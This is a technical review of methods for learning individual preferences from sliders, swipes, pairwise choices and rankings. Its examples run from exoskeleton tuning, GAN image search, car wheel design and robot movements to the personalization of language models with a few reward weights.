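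Someone's favourite setting may also change with walking speed or the weight they are lifting, and starting again for each speed would multiply the number of questions. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, added speed or load as an extra input to the Gaussian process, so that answers at one speed also inform the estimates at similar speeds. They tested this on data from nine healthy adults who had used ankle or elbow exoskeletons, rated the settings and compared them in pairs.

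With only five trials per speed or load, the average correlation between the model's estimates and those from the full data was 0.644 for the ankle and 0.476 for the elbow. Sharing answers raised these correlations to 0.720 and 0.526. Without sharing, the model would have needed about eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well. But sharing made the estimates worse in simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions. Baek and colleagues analysed the human data after collecting it, so the trial doesn't show whether people would reach a comfortable setting sooner if the shared model chose what they tried next.

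## Image and shape generators searched with sliders and choices

Exoskeleton wearers have to walk in a gait to judge it, so LineCoSpar had them try only one gait per line. Images are much quicker to judge. Someone can drag a slider to see the images along a whole line in seconds and stop at the one they like best.

The images often come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which includes a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. During training, a second network tries to tell these images from real ones, and the generator improves until that becomes difficult. Any two latent vectors z₀ and z₁ define a line, and moving a slider from t = 0 to t = 1 shows the images for

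z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁

A small step in t usually changes the image only slightly, so one face turns gradually into another. Averaging the pixels of two photographs would instead overlay one face on the other. A latent space is a learned representation, but sliders also work for representations specified by hand, such as the brightness and contrast of a photograph.

### What a slider setting reveals

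If a slider has 100 positions, stopping at one of them implies that the person prefers it to the other 99. The answer carries up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, compared with one bit for a pairwise comparison. Someone who looks along the whole line can also see both peaks if there are two, whereas golden-section search may settle on the lower one.

However, people don't set sliders that precisely. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, extend the Bradley-Terry model from two options to every position on the slider:

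P(choose position i) = exp(γuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γuⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the utility at position i, and γ is higher for more reliable answers. If utility is −20(t − 0.3)², as in the earlier example of a noisy search, and γ is 1, the settings have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The average of ten independent settings has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

This formula assumes an independent random error at each position. Neighbouring images look almost identical, so a person's errors in judging them are probably similar, and doubling the number of slider positions doesn't double the number of independent options.

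### Choosing the next line

Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, introduced a method that uses each slider setting to choose the next line. They applied it to photographs with six colour settings and to the appearance of materials, described by three or seven parameters. These representations were specified, and the researchers expected the method to suit problems with at most about a dozen parameters. It works as follows:

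1. Draw a line between two random points and ask someone to set the slider to the best image.
2. Use a Gaussian process to estimate utility from the answers so far.
3. Start the next line at the point with the highest estimated utility among those already in the data.
4. End it at the point with the greatest expected improvement, then ask for another slider setting.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new point would exceed the current best, counting zero whenever it would be worse. Suppose the current best has a utility of 1.0. A point known to have a utility of 1.1 has an expected improvement of 0.1. A point equally likely to have a utility of 0.2 or 1.6 has an expected improvement of 0.3, although its average utility is 0.9. The method therefore aims each line at a promising but uncertain region, whereas LineCoSpar draws lines in random directions.

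In the main application, a different crowd worker could answer each question. Koyama and colleagues assumed that the workers shared one underlying preference and that their answers differed only by random noise. Searching with sliders produced better designs in fewer rounds than choosing between fixed options, both in simulations and with crowd workers. The researchers say they didn't use a rating scale because every image near the optimum would get the top rating, so the answers wouldn't show which was best.

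*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020), a successor to line search, replaced the line with a plane. The person sees a grid of images from the plane, clicks the best one, and zooms in around it a few times. On synthetic test functions, this took fewer rounds than line search. The researchers used it for photographs with 12 colour settings and for human body shapes from a learned model with ten parameters. A small user study suggested that beginners could use it to edit photographs. The method assumes that a person's preferences don't change during the search.

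### Several sliders at once

A face generator's latent vector may have 512 numbers, far more than the dozen parameters that sequential line search was meant for. *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (Chong, Shen and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives users four sliders, one for each of four candidate images. The slider values, divided by their total, are the weights in an average of the candidates' latent vectors. Because the weights add up to 1, the sliders cover a three-dimensional region of the latent space.

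The algorithm records that the user prefers the chosen blend to the candidates, and fits a Gaussian process to these preferences. The blend becomes the first candidate in the next round. The second is the point with the greatest expected improvement. To stop the third from being almost the same as the second, the algorithm temporarily assumes that the second is as good as the best image so far, then recalculates the expected improvement. It finds the fourth in the same way.

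Users look at many more images than the algorithm records, since it stores only the blend and the candidates. Chong's team suggest this helps explain why the search works in such a large space. They also noticed that changing some latent numbers did not visibly change the face, so the number of dimensions that matter may be much smaller than 512. Methods that search random subspaces also rely on this number being small.

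In simulations with 512 dimensions and 20 rounds, four sliders came closer to the optimum than one slider or randomly chosen candidates. But the simulated users always found the best point in the region, which is hard to do by hand. Three people who tried to match reference images took 17.2 seconds per round with one slider and 53.4 with four. The time per dimension was about the same, at 17.2 and 17.8 seconds. Moving four sliders together lets users make diagonal changes, which a search along one fixed axis at a time can't do.

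Chong and colleagues also compared their system with iGAN, in which users draw what they want and the program finds a matching image. Eight people used both to reproduce photographs of faces. They finished sooner with the new system, and of 50 crowd workers who judged the results, 77% preferred those made with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sliders, because the new system also had painting and erasing tools and let users start from a face, while in iGAN they started from a blank canvas.

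Sliders can't produce an image that the generator can't draw. When a user asked for purple hair, the result didn't have the right hair or look like a human face. On some sliders, most of the visible change also happened within a small part of the range.

*TexSenseGAN* (Zhang, Terui and colleagues, 2024) measures how each latent number affects the output, to avoid sliders whose effects are too small to notice. These measurements form a matrix, the generator's Jacobian, and its singular value decomposition is used to choose the slider directions. The generator produces vibrations that imitate the feel of materials such as carpet or bamboo. People moved one slider at a time until a vibration felt like the target. In a test with five materials, people identified the generated vibrations 58% of the time and real recordings 74% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

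### Asking only for swipes

*SwipeGANSpace* (Nakashima, Yang and Baba, 2024) returned to pairwise comparisons because using several sliders is awkward on a phone. It shows one face at a time, and the user swipes right if they prefer it to the previous face and left if they don't.

The faces come from StyleGAN, an image generator with an intermediate latent space of 512 dimensions. The researchers sampled many points from this space, ran principal component analysis, and kept the first 4, 8 or 16 components. They then treated each component as a separate line with its own utility model. A bandit algorithm, which balances what has worked against what is still uncertain, chooses the component to change next. It picks the highest value of

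r + √(0.5 log t / N)

where t is the number of swipes so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried this component, and r is the share of those trials in which the user preferred the new face. Suppose that after 20 swipes, the algorithm has tried a component that affects age ten times, with six successes, and one that affects glasses twice, with one success. Age scores 0.99 and glasses 1.37, so the next face tests glasses.

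The new face keeps the best value found so far on every other component. If the user disliked the previous face, the component changed in that face also goes back to its earlier value. The two faces may then differ in two components, and the swipe doesn't show which difference mattered.

In simulations with ten target faces, the bandit made little difference compared with searching all the components together when there were four components, but it helped with eight and helped more with 16. Fourteen people then created avatars for six jobs, such as lawyer and teacher, on computers instead of by swiping on phones, with up to 50 comparisons per job. With four components, the median rating for efficiency was two points higher on a seven-point scale with the bandit than with the other methods. With the larger number of components (16 in the description of the experiment but 8 in its results),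 it was one point higher.

Participants therefore reported the largest benefit where the simulation had shown almost none. With only 14 participants, this could be chance. Each person also made a different avatar with each method, and some jobs were easier than others, which could also have affected the result. Users may also care about more than getting close to a target, since some said the method without the bandit kept showing them nearly identical faces.

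The bandit version had the same problem with four components. Users found the faces hard to compare and took longer to choose than when the faces were random. The faces were also less varied with four components than with eight or 16. One user wanted to change only the glasses, but other features kept changing. Others changed their minds about the avatar after seeing an unexpected face, which violates the assumption that a user's utility function is fixed. Nakashima and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight.

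### Wheel designs and impossible shapes

A generator may also produce unusable options. *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a program that draws car wheels from nine predefined parameters, including the curve, rotation and thickness of a spoke. A grid of values for these parameters gives 2,450,000 designs, but many have defects, such as a spoke that doesn't reach the rim.

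The researchers first removed designs that broke simple geometric rules, such as a spoke with negative width. They then simulated pressure on wheels with five to ten spokes and kept a design only if the simulation could calculate its displacement and stress in every case. 30,502 designs passed, about 1.2% of the total.

They then learned a smaller space from these designs. One neural network summarised an image of each spoke, because parameter values that are close together can still give very different shapes. A second network, a variational autoencoder, compressed this summary and the nine parameters into five numbers, from which it could approximately reconstruct both. The five-number representation is therefore learned, although it is based on the nine specified parameters.

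Forty people searched both spaces for ten target wheels. In each round they saw four designs and chose the one most like the target, and an algorithm used the choice to propose four more. Each person made 20 choices per target, or 200 in each space. Half the participants started with the five-dimensional space and half with the nine-dimensional one.

After 20 choices, the designs from the five-dimensional space matched the targets better (p = 7.4 × 10⁻⁷) and were more often feasible (p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵). The researchers measured the match by dividing the area two silhouettes share by the total area they cover. For eight of the ten targets, the closest design anyone reached came from the five-dimensional space. People also chose slightly faster there, taking 5.47 seconds instead of 5.82.

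Owaki and colleagues suggest that the five- and nine-dimensional spaces may suit different people, because none of the nine people who reached a best design in five dimensions was among the seven who did so in nine. This is weak evidence, since groups of nine and seven people picked independently at random from the same 40 would have nobody in common about 14% of the time.

### Fewer dimensions or fewer bad designs?

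The five-dimensional space had fewer dimensions and also left out most infeasible designs, so the human study can't separate the effects of these two differences. A simulation with 100 target wheels helps separate them because it included a third space, learned the same way but from all the designs, including the infeasible ones.

| | Infeasible designs included | Infeasible designs removed |
|---|---|---|
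| Nine original parameters | Baseline, in simulation and with people | Not tested |
| Smaller learned space | Worse than the baseline in simulation, not tested with people | Better than the baseline in simulation and with people |

Reducing the number of dimensions without first removing infeasible designs gave worse results than using the nine parameters directly. A plausible reason is that almost 99% of the designs used to learn the reduced space were infeasible, so the network mostly learned to describe shapes that no target had. Removing those designs before learning the space gave better results than using the nine parameters.

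It is still unclear whether reducing the number of dimensions helps once the designs that fail the tests are removed. To find out, the researchers would have to search the nine original parameters while skipping those designs. If that worked equally well, compressing the space would have added nothing. They suggest combining their method with existing ones that learn to avoid infeasible designs during the search, but they didn't compare them.

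The task also favoured the screened space, because all the targets came from the 30,502 designs that had passed the tests. Someone who wanted an unusual wheel that the tests had rejected would probably do worse there. The researchers acknowledge that screening could exclude unconventional but valuable designs, and recommend letting experts check what it removes.

They also gave one latent coordinate a known meaning by penalising the network during training for any difference between that coordinate and a measured property, such as the wheel's weight. The coordinate's correlation with each of three properties was about 0.99 or higher. A user who wants a light wheel can then exclude the heavier half of the range before answering any questions. This sped up the search in simulations, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped people search faster.

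Owaki's team had people match a given wheel rather than design their own, so they didn't test whether people could pursue their own ideas, change their goals partway through, or feel in control and satisfied with the result. The wheels also aren't ready for a car, since the structural test used a single simplified load and didn't cover cornering, impacts or metal fatigue.

### Passing a slider from person to person

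In most of these methods, an algorithm fits a utility function and uses it to choose new options. In Gibbs Sampling with People, the slider settings themselves determine each new point in the search. The procedure starts from a random point, and a person adjusts one coordinate until, for example, a colour looks most like lavender. The next question starts from the resulting point and concerns the next coordinate. After the last coordinate, the procedure returns to the first.

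One person can answer every question in the chain, or a different person can answer each one, in which case the chain reflects what the group has in common. If people choose positions according to the slider formula above, the chain eventually visits each point in proportion to exp(γu). It therefore keeps moving among the good options instead of stopping at the best, which is useful for finding the range of colours people associate with a word.

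A higher γ keeps the chain closer to the best options, and as γ goes to infinity, the chain becomes coordinate descent with exact line searches. Researchers can raise the effective γ by asking several people the same question and passing on the average of their answers. If utility is quadratic along each line, averaging n independent settings has the same effect as multiplying γ by n. When γ is 1, the chain visits a point e (about 2.7) times as often as one whose utility is lower by 1. Averaging five settings at each step raises this ratio to e⁵ (about 148).

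Averaging can fail when preferences along a line have several peaks. In another experiment, participants adjusted musical intervals to make chords pleasant, and their settings clustered around most whole numbers of semitones, but not around six. If half of a group chose five semitones and the other half chose seven, the average would be six, an interval that few of them liked. Using the peak of a smoothed histogram instead avoids this problem. Harrison and colleagues tried both methods.

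### Sliders against two-option choices

Harrison's team compared their method with an older one, Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People, in which a person chooses between the current colour and a random variation of it, and the chain moves to the chosen colour. The experiment used eight words, including "chocolate" and "sunset", and a specified representation of colour by hue, saturation and lightness. Each chain had 30 steps, shared among different people, and 422 people took part.

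Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider chains reached higher ratings sooner. They were still better after the researchers accounted for sliders taking longer, and after changes to the size of the random variations and the wording of the question. Averaging ten slider settings per step improved the ratings further but required ten times as many answers.

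Each answer in the slider chains carried more information than in the older method, and only one coordinate changed at a time, whereas the older method's random variations could change all three. Harrison and colleagues think both differences may have helped, the second because colours that differ in only one respect may be easier to compare, but this experiment can't show how much each contributed.

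They then applied the method to faces from StyleGAN, a learned representation. They kept the first ten principal components and let each vary by up to two standard deviations from the average face. Participants adjusted faces to look more "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" or "youthful". Each word had three chains of 50 steps, and each step used the average of five people's settings. Another 179 people rated the faces as matching the words well after one pass through the ten components, which takes 50 answers per chain.

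These faces show the participants' stereotypes, not what trustworthy or intelligent people look like. They also reflect the photographs used to train StyleGAN. Most of the faces were white, and Harrison's team found biases in those photographs that may partly explain this. The team therefore advises against using such results to train other systems unless the purpose is to study stereotypes.

### Language models as judges

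The same procedure can reveal what a language model associates with a word. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) replaced the slider by giving GPT-4 a colour code with one of its three numbers missing and asking for the number that best matched an object. The chains usually stabilised within ten steps, much sooner than chains based on choices between two colours.

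The two-option chains came closest to the human distribution of colours for four of the six objects, but they were still far from it, with distances between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means no overlap. The human data came from averaged slider settings, which have less spread than individual ones, so the averaging may account for some of the gap.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, extended the approach to language models that can look at images. They first considered letting the model move a slider, as a person would. But each movement required a new image and another turn of conversation, and a model could keep adjusting indefinitely. The models also moved the slider back and forth in tiny steps or jumped between its ends. The researchers therefore replaced the slider with pairwise choices but still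 changed only one coordinate at a time.

At each step, the procedure draws a random new value for one coordinate, the model chooses between the old image and the new one, and the chain moves to the chosen image. If the model chooses the new image with the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring it, the chain visits images in proportion to exp(u), where u is an image's utility. If the model always chose the image with the higher utility, the procedure would search for an optimum instead, and the chain would no longer show how much variation the model accepts.

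The images came from FLUX, a text-to-image generator. For each subject, such as faces, the researchers learned 64 axes from the variation in its images and selected by hand ten with a recognisable effect to search. Four models judged images for 23 descriptions, with ten chains of 2,000 choices for each model and description, which is more than most people would make.

For faces described as intelligent, hardworking or serious, the models most strongly favoured the axis that added glasses. All four models also favoured lower values on an axis labelled "East Asian" for faces described as attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking. Cherep and colleagues describe such results as possible biases that need further study. They can't tell whether a preference comes from the model's training or from its interaction with the image generator, or whether it would affect real decisions.

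The researchers also asked the models to rate or compare images in which one slider varied while the other nine stayed fixed. These simpler tests found weaker preferences. Their results differed more from those of the chains when the sliders' effects depended on one another. Testing each slider separately can't detect this dependence, but the chains can because the model adjusts each slider with the others at the values it has already chosen.

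## Robot behaviours searched in a learned space

Engineers could describe an exoskeleton's gait with a few parameters, but the qualities that make a robot's handover of a cup pleasant are harder to list. The raw record of a movement is much too long to search. In one simulated task for a robot arm, each movement has 21 steps of 97 numbers, or 2,037 in total. An autoencoder, like the one for wheel designs, can compress this record, but it keeps whatever helps reconstruction, which may not be what people care about. Several methods therefore use human judgments or demonstrations to shape the compressed space before anyone searches it for their own preferences.

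### Asking which movements are alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three robot arm movements and ask which two are most alike. They assume two movements seem similar to a person if they match in everything that matters to that person, even if the arm takes a different path. For example, two routes for carrying a mug may look different but both stay close to the table and far from a laptop.

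A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers. Let A and B be the two movements that the person considers alike, N the third, and d the squared distance between two movements in the learned space. Training adjusts the network to minimise

max(d(A, B) − d(A, N) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, N) + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much farther N has to be from A than B is. If α is 1, d(A, B) is 1 and d(A, N) is 1.5, the first term is 0.5. Training brings A and B together and pushes N away until d(A, N) is at least 1 more than d(A, B), which makes the term zero.

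The formula doesn't depend on which movement anyone likes, so people with opposite preferences can help build the same space. Each person then answers pairwise comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model estimates their utility from the learned numbers.

Bobu's team first tested the method with simulated users who judged similarity by four known features. They compared it with a variational autoencoder, a network with random weights, and networks trained on the preferences of one, ten or 50 simulated users. After 1,000 similarity answers, the method predicted preferences better than all of these. After 100 answers about the robot arm, it did no better than the random network. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than the random one, perhaps because they learned features that only happened to correlate with the training users' choices.

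Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the simulated arm. The space learned from their similarity answers predicted the two relevant features, distance from the table and from the laptop, about twice as well as a random network. It also predicted held-out preferences better (p = 0.025), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. A space trained on nine people's similarity answers worked about as well for the tenth person (p = 0.043).

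The researchers told participants about both features beforehand and assigned each person a preference, such as keeping the arm high because of smoke in the kitchen. The study therefore shows that a shared space can serve several goals, but not that similarity questions can reveal features the researchers hadn't thought of. Some participants also struggled to judge similarity when two movements matched in one feature but differed in the other.

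### Learning from what people try out

Similarity questions are extra work for someone who just wants to customise a robot. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, instead learned from what people did while customising one. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds things around a room. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, and meant, for example, that the robot was searching. Participants browsed up to 100 options at a time and tried the interesting ones on the robot. Each person made about 73 such choices, spending around nine seconds on each.

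The method, CLEA, divides the options offered into those the person tried and those they ignored. It repeatedly draws two options from one group (A and B) and one from the other (N), then minimises the same formula as for similarity questions. This is a rougher signal than a direct judgment of similarity, because two ignored sounds may have nothing in common except that one person skipped both.

To test the learned spaces, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people rank signals, five at a time, in ten rounds. They fitted a neural network to 70% of each person's data and measured its accuracy on the rest. The baselines were a random network, large pretrained video and audio models, and two kinds of autoencoder. CLEA combined with an ordinary autoencoder reached about 97% for videos and 94% for sounds, significantly better than any baseline. It also reached about 97% for head movements, but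 the random network did about equally well on those. Fitting each person's utility directly to the raw recordings gave 94% for videos, 90% for sounds and 57% for head movements.

These accuracies may be too high. A ranking of five signals implies ten pairwise comparisons. If some of these were in the training data and others in the test data, the training data could have implied some of the test answers, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

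Using a weighted sum of the learned numbers as the utility worked less well. The researchers tried spaces with 8 to 128 dimensions and treated the position of each person's favourite signal as their true preference vector. The best cosine alignment with this vector, averaged over 100 comparisons, was 0.44 (an angle of 64 degrees), for sounds in eight dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the best score for sounds fell to 0.18. Some version of CLEA was best in 13 of the 15 combinations of signal type and dimension, but the winning version varied, and CLEA without an autoencoder scored only 0.01 for videos in eight dimensions. A designer would therefore need test data to choose between versions.

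### Styles that a person can click

*PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) learns a space of styles from demonstrations of several tasks, such as following a car on a highway and crossing an intersection. One network encodes the task, and another encodes the style as a point with coordinates from −1 to 1. A decoder reconstructs the demonstration from both. Without making any pairwise comparisons, the user can then click a point in the style space and watch how the robot would perform every task in that style.

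Training needs a few labels, which people provide by grouping demonstrations from different tasks that show the same extreme style, such as driving fast and close to other cars. The network minimises the error in reconstructing all the demonstrations plus the error of a simple classifier that predicts the group from the style point. This gives demonstrations in the same group nearly the same style point, so the task code has to account for the differences between them.

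The researchers want each point to represent the same style in every task, and each style to change steadily along its axis. Steady change also makes line search easier. Suppose a passenger likes a top speed of 80 km/h best. Their utility has one peak if speed rises steadily from 60 to 100 along an axis, but two if speed rises to 100 and then falls back to 60. With two peaks, golden-section search may no longer work.

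Nemlekar's team cite a theorem that the classifier's error is lowest when the extreme styles are equally far apart at the edge of the space. This puts two extremes at opposite ends of a line. But their driving task had two style dimensions and four extremes, and four points in a plane can't all be equally far apart, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that task's layout. The evidence comes from simulations with 16 driving demonstrations, eight of them extreme, in which PECAN produced styles that were more consistent and changed more steadily than those from training without labels or with labels for intermediate styles.

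However, the network was given the correct number of style dimensions. Labelling every combination of extremes also becomes impractical as this number grows, from four combinations with two dimensions to 64 with six.

In two user studies, one with a robot arm and one on driving, participants preferred PECAN to earlier methods and found it easier to use. The difference grew as they gained experience. A new user has to learn which behaviours each part of the space corresponds to, because the axes have no names.

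### Turning one quality up or down

In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), users can ask for more or less of a named quality, such as the softness of a robot's steps. The designers specify which qualities make up the representation, and a network learns to measure them from examples.

In the main version, the designers order about 200 recorded movements by each quality. A Bradley-Terry model turns these orderings into scores, using "has softer steps" in place of "is preferred". A second network learns to reward movements whose scores are close to a set of targets. When the user asks for softer steps, the system raises the softness target and uses binary search to narrow down the level they want. Another version skips the scores and learns to make the smallest noticeable change in the requested direction.

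Guan and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks with nine qualities in total. For each task, they chose 20 target behaviours at random and counted the requests needed to get close to each. Successful searches averaged between 2.5 and 12.2 requests, depending on the task and version. Learning from pairwise comparisons took 85 to 162 answers on three tasks and nearly always failed on the fourth, which required a virtual snake to move in a particular way.

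The low numbers are plausible because the targets only had to be matched to within about a fifth to a tenth of each quality's range, and three halvings are enough to distinguish eight levels. But the comparison leaves out the designers' work in ordering the examples, which is worthwhile only if many people use the result. The targets were also combinations of the named qualities, so every target was something a user could ask for.

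Binary search got stuck when changing the target score didn't change the movement. In one case, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 didn't produce a larger step. The axis measured step size reasonably well but couldn't reliably control it, because the second network hadn't learned to produce the requested movement. Such failures were most common near the extremes of a quality.

### Ranking options from the whole space

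Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, search every dimension at once. Their algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, builds on an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which keeps a Gaussian cloud of candidate points and moves it towards those that people rank highly. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the learned coordinates. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw many points from the cloud.
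2. Divide them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and show the movement at the centre of each cluster.
3. Ask the person to rank these movements.
4. Move the middle of the cloud towards the higher-ranked movements, and stretch it in directions that have led to improvements.
5. Use the ranking to update the estimated weights.

The second step is the information-gain step. Ordinary CMA-ES shows the person random points from the cloud, which can be almost identical. In a one-dimensional cloud with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are less than 0.25 apart 14% of the time. Dividing a large sample from that cloud into two clusters puts the centres about 1.6 apart, which gives the person a much clearer choice.

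The ranking model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If three movements have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best one first with probability 0.67, then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct with probability 0.49.

Ranking several options at once takes fewer questions than comparing them in pairs, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the person's effort or the robot's time. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a ranking can give up to 4.6 bits, compared with one for a pairwise comparison. Sorting four options two at a time can take five comparisons, though, so the person may be doing about as much judging per bit. Ranking three new movements gives at most 2.6 bits, less than one per movement, while LineCoSpar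 gets up to one bit from each new gait by comparing it with the previous one.

### Results from 4 to 32 dimensions

Dennler's team compared CMA-ES-IG with ordinary CMA-ES and with a method called Infogain, which chooses the most informative options without trying to show good ones. In each test, 100 simulated users completed 30 rankings of four options. The table gives the average alignment and regret over the whole session, so methods that learn early score better.

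| Dimensions | CMA-ES-IG: alignment, regret | CMA-ES: alignment, regret | Infogain: alignment, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.882, 0.265 | 0.908, 0.157 | 0.928, 0.116 |
| 8 | 0.810, 0.492 | 0.847, 0.413 | 0.849, 0.332 |
| 16 | 0.718, 0.759 | 0.692, 0.995 | 0.606, 1.243 |
| 32 | 0.517, 1.453 | 0.457, 1.876 | 0.374, 2.115 |

Infogain was the most accurate in four and eight dimensions, and CMA-ES-IG in 16 and 32. CMA-ES-IG's advantage over ordinary CMA-ES was statistically significant for regret in both 16 and 32 dimensions, but for alignment only in 32. Even so, an alignment of 0.517 corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees, so having many dimensions still reduces accuracy when all of them are searched at once.

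CMA-ES-IG also showed the simulated users better options on average than either alternative at every dimension. Infogain's options had an average utility of about zero throughout. Infogain learns most from options that its current estimate rates equally. If it estimates that someone cares only about speed, it shows movements with the same speed that differ in other ways. Even as its estimate improves, it keeps showing movements the person finds mediocre, so the robot doesn't appear to learn.

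Infogain was slower to compute in large spaces, taking 6.3 seconds to prepare a question in 32 dimensions, compared with 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

The researchers then tried four-dimensional representations of spacecraft landings, driving, robot faces and robot voices. They specified the face parameters by hand, but took the driving space from a variational autoencoder and the voice space from principal components. Infogain again had the highest alignment on all four. CMA-ES-IG was meant to come within 0.03 of Infogain's alignment, and did for the first three. For voices, CMA-ES-IG's alignment is 0.80 in one of the paper's tables and 0.93 in another, and only the second is within that margin.

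### Visible progress in a study with people

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot called Blossom to make happy, sad or angry gestures. Autoencoders had learned a four-dimensional space from 1,000 handovers and a six-dimensional one from 1,500 gestures. Participants used all three algorithms on each robot, ranking three movements at a time. They could also save a favourite, an option Dennler and colleagues added because people in a pilot study needed to refer back to earlier movements.

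Participants rated CMA-ES-IG 5.50 on average for ease of use, compared with 4.87 for CMA-ES (p = 0.016) and 5.13 for Infogain. The difference between CMA-ES-IG and Infogain could easily be chance. Participants also rated how much the robot seemed to adapt to them, giving averages of 5.18 for CMA-ES-IG, 4.69 for CMA-ES and 4.48 for Infogain. When they ranked the algorithms from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and Infogain 0.63.

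People preferred CMA-ES-IG in spaces of four and six dimensions, although it had been the least accurate method in simulations with four and eight. They may care more about seeing the robot improve than about a small gain in accuracy. However, the study measured their impressions, not how well the estimated weights predicted their choices. Nobody searched a space of 16 or 32 dimensions.

None of the algorithms was restricted to a line, so we can't tell whether people would have preferred one-dimensional questions. Some users of SwipeGANSpace found such questions hard to answer. However, a line through the current favourite, as in LineCoSpar, at least keeps good options available.

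### When the space leaves something out

A learned space omits a feature if movements that differ in that feature get almost the same coordinates. In an example from the work on CLEA, gestures that express fear and excitement can have very similar joint positions, so an autoencoder places them close together even though they mean very different things to people. Someone looking for an excited gesture may then get a frightened one, and more searching in that space will not reliably separate the two.

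Suppose a person's utility for a handover is its speed, plus 2 if the cup stays upright, but the learned space represents only speed. The preferences the model learns then depend on how speed correlates with tilt in the movements it shows the person.

If each movement is equally likely to be upright or tilted, regardless of speed, the answers just look noisier. When one movement is faster by 1, the person prefers it 67% of the time, instead of the 73% expected when both cups are upright. The model still learns that the person likes speed but underestimates how much. It can't learn to keep the cup upright, so a movement chosen for its speed may well spill the drink.

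If the faster movement always tilts the cup, its utility is lower by 1 and the person chooses it only 27% of the time. The learned model then treats speed as something they dislike, although they like it. More comparisons of the same kind only increase its confidence in this error. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the error if faster movements also always tilt the cup in the test set. Neither will alignment measured within the learned space, because that space has no coordinate for the missing feature. The error appears only when the robot can choose between a slow movement that spills the drink and a fast one that doesn't.

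One way to look for features missing from the learned space is to ask people to choose between two movements with nearly the same coordinates. The fitted model predicts that they will choose each about half the time, so if someone consistently prefers one, the space probably leaves out something they care about.

Learning the space from people reduces this risk only for features that the contributors notice and that vary across the examples. If most contributors ignore whether a cup tilts, similarity training may push upright and tilted movements together. The held-out participant in Bobu's study did well with a space built from other people's answers, but everyone's assigned preferences concerned the same two features. Likewise, PECAN can't offer a style that no demonstration contains.

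## Language models fitted to a person with a few weights

Bobu's team built one learned space for a robot arm and then fitted each person's preferences within it. Researchers do something similar for language models, first using many people's comparisons to learn a few base rewards, which are functions that each score an answer. Everyone shares these base rewards, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine how much weight that user gives each one. The user's utility for an answer is again a weighted sum, here of its scores on the base rewards. Fitting separate weights to each person also avoids the cycles that can appear in a group's pooled preferences.

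### Two base rewards and one angle

Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for informality, and a user's true weights for them are 2 and 1, respectively. As in the trade-off between two goals, a single angle describes these weights, in this case 26.6 degrees. But here the angle can lie anywhere on the full circle, because people who dislike detail or informality have negative weights.

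| How answer A differs from answer B | What choosing A implies if there are no mistakes | Angles left | Chance that this user chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more detailed | Weight on detail is positive | −90° to 90° | 88% |
| 1 more informal | Weight on informality is positive | 0° to 90° | 73% |
| 1 more detailed, 1 less informal | Detail matters more than informality | 0° to 45° | 73% |

Each error-free answer halves the range of possible angles, so eight would narrow it to 1.4 degrees. But this user would give all three answers in the table only 47% of the time. The weight-fitting methods below therefore use each answer to make some weights more likely than others, rather than to rule out half the angles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing A in the first question multiplies the odds that the weight on detail is 2 rather than −2 by 7.4.

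Logistic regression is the usual way to combine the answers. With only a few answers, some set of weights often predicts all of them correctly, and multiplying those weights by ten makes the model assign the answers an even higher probability. The regression therefore needs a penalty on large weights.

### Reward factorization

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce the base rewards, so the representation is learned. Their training data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry records which answer that person preferred. The method fits weights for each person and base rewards for each answer to reproduce the table.

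The weights and the base rewards are unknown at the start, and training from random starting values gave unreliable results. The researchers therefore began with singular value decomposition, which finds the closest approximation to a table in a given number of dimensions. They then adjusted the weights and the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The choices don't determine the base rewards uniquely. For example, the network could replace detail and informality with their sum and difference, and adjusting everyone's weights to match would leave every prediction the same. To find out what the learned dimensions measured, Shenfeld's team gave GPT-4 the answers with the highest and lowest scores on each, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

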